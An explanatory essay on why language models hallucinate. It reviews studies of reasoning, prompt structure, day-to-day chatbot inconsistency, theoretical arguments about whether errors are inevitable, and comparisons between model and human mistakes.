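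Reasoning does not always make a model more likely to decline a question it can't answer. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which adding reasoning made models decline less often. On Fan and colleagues' own short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning on, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests newer models by checking their statements against a known artificial world, in this case a grid. On 12 of its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 19.5% of the time in its ordinary setting and 17.8% in one marked "T", apparently for "thinking". Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.0% to 17.9%, though it was higher in the "T" setting on four of the 12 tasks. The older o3 had a lower rate than both models in either setting, at 15.5%. These differences are small, and the researchers picked the tasks because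 several models had done badly on them.

### Stating the task before answering

Models that recommended walking to the car wash didn't need a web search to know that a car has to be there. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher who develops an interview-coaching program, tested which additions to the prompt would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 use that knowledge. One was an instruction to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports 20 trials of each prompt:

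| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert role | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the four-part instruction | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the instruction and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway. They helped much less than the instruction, which added no information about the car. The difference between 6 and 17 successes is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate of each success rate. For 17 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%.

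Jo's explanation is that a model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own working, so once it has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation. In all 17 correct responses, the stated task was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits the explanation, but Jo didn't control how the model described the task, so something else could have led to both the description and the answer.

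When the model answered "walk", Jo asked how the car would get washed. The model then corrected itself at least 95% of the time without the four-part instruction, and in two of three cases with the instruction alone. Written reasoning might make the model less likely to correct a wrong answer, but three cases are far too few to tell.

The follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials with the short prompt. When Jo put the same instruction inside the coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

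Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, a response began with "Short answer: Walk." but ended by recommending driving, because the reasoning in between showed that the car had to be there. A user who read only the first line would have got the wrong answer.

That response shows that the order can matter, but order doesn't explain most of the failures. In the 20 trials that all failed, Jo's scoring program found no mention that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model had apparently missed the requirement altogether rather than reached the right conclusion too late. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, and either might have caused the failures.

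Jo also never tested Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so it isn't clear how much of its perfect score came from the instruction. Both studies have one author and use one question, and all the trials used Claude models. The studies are good evidence that the wording of a prompt can determine whether a model uses what it has learned, but they don't show that this instruction would help with other problems.

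### Answers that change from day to day

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once sees only one of the answers it might have given. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated information as if it were current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

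TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the report, gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days, counting the women's European Championship, but 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

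A model relying on its training alone would produce outdated answers like these. Text written before a change gives the old prime minister or the old rate, so the old answer has the stronger prior. An up-to-date page could outweigh that prior if the chatbot searches for one and gives it enough weight.

Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked on 4 August how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210, which still included the arrivals on 1 August. It had recent figures but combined them wrongly, so more careful reasoning would have helped, as would finding the official half-year total.

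Full Fact's examples don't show why an answer changed from one day to the next. The chatbot may have found different pages, the company may have updated the model, or the software may have drawn a different answer at random. Random draws alone can produce a good deal of variation. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge each of more than 700 scientific claims ten times, in identical words. About 80% of its answers were correct, but for several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. If a chatbot answered the same true-or-false question every day, independently and with a 70% chance of being right, its answer would change from one day to the next 42% of the time.

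Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots sounded equally confident whether their information was right or out of date. Asking again another day might have exposed the mistake about the football trophy, but it wouldn't expose an old figure that a chatbot gives every time.

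## Whether the errors are inherent

Search, longer reasoning and abstention reduce errors but do not eliminate them. Calling some of the remaining errors inherent could mean that no guesser can avoid them, that no system with limited memory can, or that no model trained only to imitate examples can. It could also mean only that today's models keep making them. People often support one of these claims with evidence for another. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, note that a journalist and an online encyclopedia have presented theorems about all computer programs as a fundamental limit of language models.

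### A theorem about all computer programs

The Bayes error is unavoidable for any guesser with the same input, but this limit comes from the input rather than from the model.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim: every language model must hallucinate, even on questions with clear answers. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model is a computer program that always produces an output.
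2. Each input has exactly one correct output, and any other output is a hallucination.
3. The correct outputs can follow any rule that a computer program could carry out.
4. Inputs can be of any length, so there are infinitely many of them.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the inputs. Then choose the correct answers so that the first differs from the first model's output, the second from the second model's output, and so on:

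| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. We can make each one wrong infinitely often by choosing an answer to each input n that differs from the outputs of all the first n models on that input. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about input 5 and every input after it.

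The proof defines the correct answers as whatever the models don't output. It shows that for any given list of models, some set of correct answers would make every model on the list err, but not that the facts people ask about form such a set. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. That step doesn't establish how often a model fails on real questions, and they acknowledge that their approach offers little insight into probabilities.

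Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples of tasks that take too long to compute, such as listing every string of length $n$ made from two letters. There are $2^n$ of these strings, which is about a million for $n=20$ and a billion for $n=30$. If a model's computing time grows only as a power of the input's length, it can't write out the whole list beyond some $n$. But it could output "I can't list them all" instead of a wrong list. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

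### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which every possible program fails on the same set of correct answers. They object to the practical conclusion, because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that almost never occur. For example, if someone draws a whole number at random, with a chance of 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on, the chance of drawing a number above 20 is about one in a million, although there are infinitely many such numbers.

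They then prove that training can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. This requires enough training examples with acceptable answers, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. The proof uses a program that memorises every training example and returns an empty answer to anything else. With enough examples, it will have memorised nearly every question users are likely to ask.

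The number of training examples needed can be enormous. If inputs consist of the 26 letters of the alphabet and spaces, and 99% of them are at most ten characters long, the formula requires about $2\times10^{19}$ examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 3% for at least 97% of training sets. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need this many, since language has patterns that reduce the number. They assumed no patterns to match the theorem they were answering, and they show that under such weak assumptions no other method would need far fewer examples.

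Suzuki and colleagues' result is a good answer to the computability argument, but it doesn't show that developers can make errors negligible in practice. It is also compatible with the singleton bound for birthdays, which concerns the facts missing from a particular training set, whereas they let the training set grow until almost nothing is missing. They conclude that any practical problems are due to the data or the algorithm, which is true in their setting but little help if nobody can collect the necessary data.

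They also argue that engineers routinely accept very rare failures, for example in data compression, but they acknowledge that the acceptable failure rate depends on the application.

### Questions unlike the training data

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who wasn't involved in the computability paper, rejects the premise that future questions will resemble the training data. He argues that a useful system has to answer questions it hasn't seen before, but its experience is finite, and nobody can fix in advance which tasks it will face or guarantee that past regularities will hold. He concludes that the system must generalise and that some of its generalisations will be wrong.

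His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is eventually slaughtered. He also relies on a "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning, according to which no learned rule is better than another without assumptions about future cases.

Xu doesn't count every error as a hallucination. He calls an answer outdated if the world has changed since training, as when a chatbot names a former prime minister as the current one. If a model contradicts a fact in its training data, further training can in principle correct the error. He considers only false generalisation inevitable.

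He also criticises the computability proof, arguing that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many, and a large enough training set could contain them all. This is correct but has no practical value, because there are about $10^{143}$ possible strings of 100 letters and spaces, far more than anyone could collect.

Xu argues convincingly that errors will never disappear altogether, but his argument gives no error rate and applies equally to people. The "no free lunch" theorem also has little force where the world has stable patterns. Xu accepts that some exist, because otherwise no learner could adapt at all. The rules of arithmetic, for example, won't change, so if a model has learned to add correctly, its method will keep working.

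### What limited memory implies

Running out of memory is a more specific cause of error than an uncertain future. Kalai and colleagues suspected that models invent citations partly because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out what the best possible use of limited memory would look like. They assume that:

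- The facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them.
- True statements are very rare among all the plausible ones.
- The training data are perfect, and the model may treat any statement that isn't a known fact as false.
- The model has a limited number of bits to store information about the facts.

The model scores each statement between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. The third assumption makes this easier than it would be in real life, since the model never has to guess about facts missing from its training data.

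A program can save memory by storing a short fingerprint of each fact instead of the whole fact. It will then recognise every fact, but it will also accept any false statement whose fingerprint happens to match. If the program accepts every fact and a share $q$ of the false statements, the minimum memory is

$$\text{bits per fact}=\log_2\frac1q$$

In one of their experiments, the "facts" were 10,000 random codes of 13 digits, out of ten trillion possible codes. For a set of that size, the formula gives these minimum errors:

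| Memory per fact | Share of false codes accepted | Number of false codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 billion |
| 20 bits | about 1 in a million | about 10 million |

With 20 bits per fact, the program would almost always reject a random false code, but the false codes it accepts would still outnumber the 10,000 real ones by about a thousand to one. If it produced a code by choosing at random among those it accepts, the code would nearly always be false.

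Guo and Li also explain why the errors come with high confidence. Under cross-entropy loss, the best solution for a model short of memory gives every fact the same high score and each false statement either zero or that same high score. The memory required depends only on how many false statements share the facts' score, so giving other false statements a middling score would increase the loss without saving any memory.

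This theorem gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of memory, so it is more informative than the computability theorem. But nobody knows how many bits a commercial model devotes to a particular kind of fact. Guo and Li argue that the number may be far smaller than the model's size suggests, because training discourages pure memorisation and the same memory must also hold grammar, reasoning and other things.

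The researchers tested the prediction by training tiny networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high scores as the real ones, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They also further trained a pretrained model with two billion parameters on the 13-digit codes and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. This model came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between information used and error rate.

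These tests support the theory for judging isolated strings, which is a simpler task than writing an answer. The limit also applies only to what the model stores. A model that can look up a code in a database doesn't have to remember it, which Guo and Li give as a reason retrieval works.

### Saying something new

Even with unlimited memory, a model trained to imitate text still makes statements about facts that follow no pattern and that its training data didn't cover. Kalai and Vempala described this problem.

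Das and Srivastava, who showed that giving up calibration is no escape, also give a minimum rate of error. It depends on the innovation rate, the share of a model's output that wasn't in its training data. They assume that at most $K$ statements are true, and that all the $U$ unseen statements are equally likely to be among them. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta U}\right)$$

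For example, suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and ten million unseen ones. If 20% of a model's output is new, then with 99% probability at least 19.8% of its output is false. Choosing the new statements differently doesn't help. If the model spreads its probability over many, nearly all of them will be false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false too.

Like the singleton bound, this one fits birthdays but not sums, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

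Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment that deliberately broke this assumption. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether the new texts could pass as reviews. The share that couldn't pass closely followed the innovation rate. But this test measured whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true. Texts copied from the training data couldn't count as hallucinations, so some connection between the two rates was inevitable.

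All of this concerns a model that learns only from examples of text. Das and Srivastava point out that feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping a model from producing new statements. For example, if a program checks each proposed proof or runs each piece of code, the model gets information about which new outputs are wrong. Developers already use such checks in post-training, so a limit on models that only imitate text doesn't necessarily apply to finished assistants.

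### Whether declining to answer solves the problem

In a post accompanying their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They also say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible for anyone to answer. These statements are consistent because Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a confident false answer, so a model that replies "I don't know" to an unanswerable question has not hallucinated.

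Their reply is right about what is logically possible, because a program that answers from a fixed list and declines everything else will never invent a birthday. But declining doesn't supply the missing birthday. In the post's comparison on SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini because it declined far more often, but its share of right answers was slightly lower (22% against 24%).

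Abstention also depends on a reliable signal of doubt. With a perfect signal, a model that can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions would answer those 60 and decline the other 40. If the signal instead flags 80% of the questions the model can't answer and 10% of those it can, the model gives 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and declines 38 questions. About 13% of its answers are still wrong. A stricter threshold would remove more of the errors, but it would also remove more right answers.

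Kalai and colleagues argue that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example supports their argument, but it also shows that the decision is harder with partial knowledge, which is what led models to invent details about real but obscure artworks. The models that miscounted legs had no useful signal of uncertainty, since they reported high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

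Guo and Li's theorem implies that a system with ten bits of memory per fact must accept about one in 1,000 false statements if it recognises every fact. If it may reject half of the facts, the minimum falls to about one in four million, because it can use nearly all of its memory for the other half. However, this requires a system that stores fewer facts more precisely. Adding a threshold to a model that has spread its memory over all the facts won't work, because the false statements it accepts have the same score as the true ones.

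Bowen Xu raises two further objections. The first is that a system that declined to answer anything outside its records would be useless. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to double 1. The second is that a separate program that detects false answers will also meet cases unlike its training data, so it will make mistakes too. This rules out a perfect detector, but one that caught nine out of ten false answers would still prevent most of the harm.

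### Whether language models are the problem

The theorems don't show whether today's models make more errors than they need to. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that their uneven ability probably results from intrinsic limitations of language models. She says a language model learns by predicting the next word in text that others have written, whereas people look for information out of curiosity, act on the world and care about what happens as a result. She infers that whatever internal picture of the world a language model has, it isn't like ours, and she takes its strange mistakes as evidence of this.

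One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from a test by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. All the models in the test did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this one. Mitchell contrasts this with people, whose skill at one task is often a good guide to their skill at similar ones.

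She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In autumn 2025, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Sutskever does not dismiss language models. In 2023, he argued that a network that learns to predict text accurately must learn about the world and the people in it. The two views are compatible, because a model could learn a lot about the world and still apply that knowledge to new cases less reliably than a person would.

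The evidence for unevenness is stronger than the evidence for its cause. None of Mitchell's examples compares a model that learned by acting on the world with a similar one that learned only from text. She also describes how developers train chatbots further on conversations and human feedback, and concludes that chatbots are complex software systems rather than simply language models. An argument based on next-word prediction therefore covers only part of how chatbots learn.

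Recent progress is the best argument against her view. A weakness intrinsic to language models shouldn't shrink quickly with each new generation. Yet the best score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months in 2026. Simply writing out its reasoning let DeepSeek-R1 count letters that a closely related model couldn't.

Mitchell's partial answer is that benchmarks exaggerate ability. A model may have seen the questions during training, or may get the right answers for the wrong reasons. She points out that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. This explanation is less convincing for puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. But progress on one weakness doesn't show that models generalise as well as people, especially if developers trained for that weakness. The models of summer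 2026 still got about half of CounterCount's altered pictures wrong, while people got almost all of them right.

So the record is evidence against fixed limits on particular tasks, but Sutskever's broader claim remains open. A good test would be to teach the same skill to a model and to people, then compare how much they improve at related skills they haven't practised.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

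People guess from expectation too. Bowen Xu compares false memories in models to the Mandela effect, so called because many people wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. He recommends designing systems whose mistakes people can understand. Mitchell, however, thinks models make mistakes unlike people's. Comparing overall accuracy can't settle whether the mistakes are alike, since a person and a model could both score 80% and fail on different questions.

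Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed checking whether two guessers make errors on the same items. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two guessers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree in this sense on some items by chance:

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible:

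$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two guessers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Out of every 100 items, each guesser then gets 20 wrong, and both are wrong on the same 12 items, compared with four by chance.

A 2020 study compared the errors of people and image-recognition networks. Networks with different designs made very similar errors to one another, but the consistency between networks and people was only slightly above chance, so the two were probably using different strategies. The study covered image classifiers, so it doesn't tell us how closely the errors of current language models match those of people.

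The leg-counting experiment suggests that some of the difference between people and models comes from how much evidence they use. People often gave the usual number of legs after a brief glimpse but rarely when they had two seconds to look, while the models nearly always gave it. These totals don't show whether people and models were wrong about the same animals.

People and networks sometimes make the same mistakes. Rideaux and Welchman trained a small network on photographs of ordinary scenes, and it misjudged the motion of faint shapes much as people do. This overlap matters when one guesser checks another's work. A second network with similar tendencies will miss many of the first one's errors, whereas a person who takes the time to look will catch most mistakes like an extra leg in a picture.
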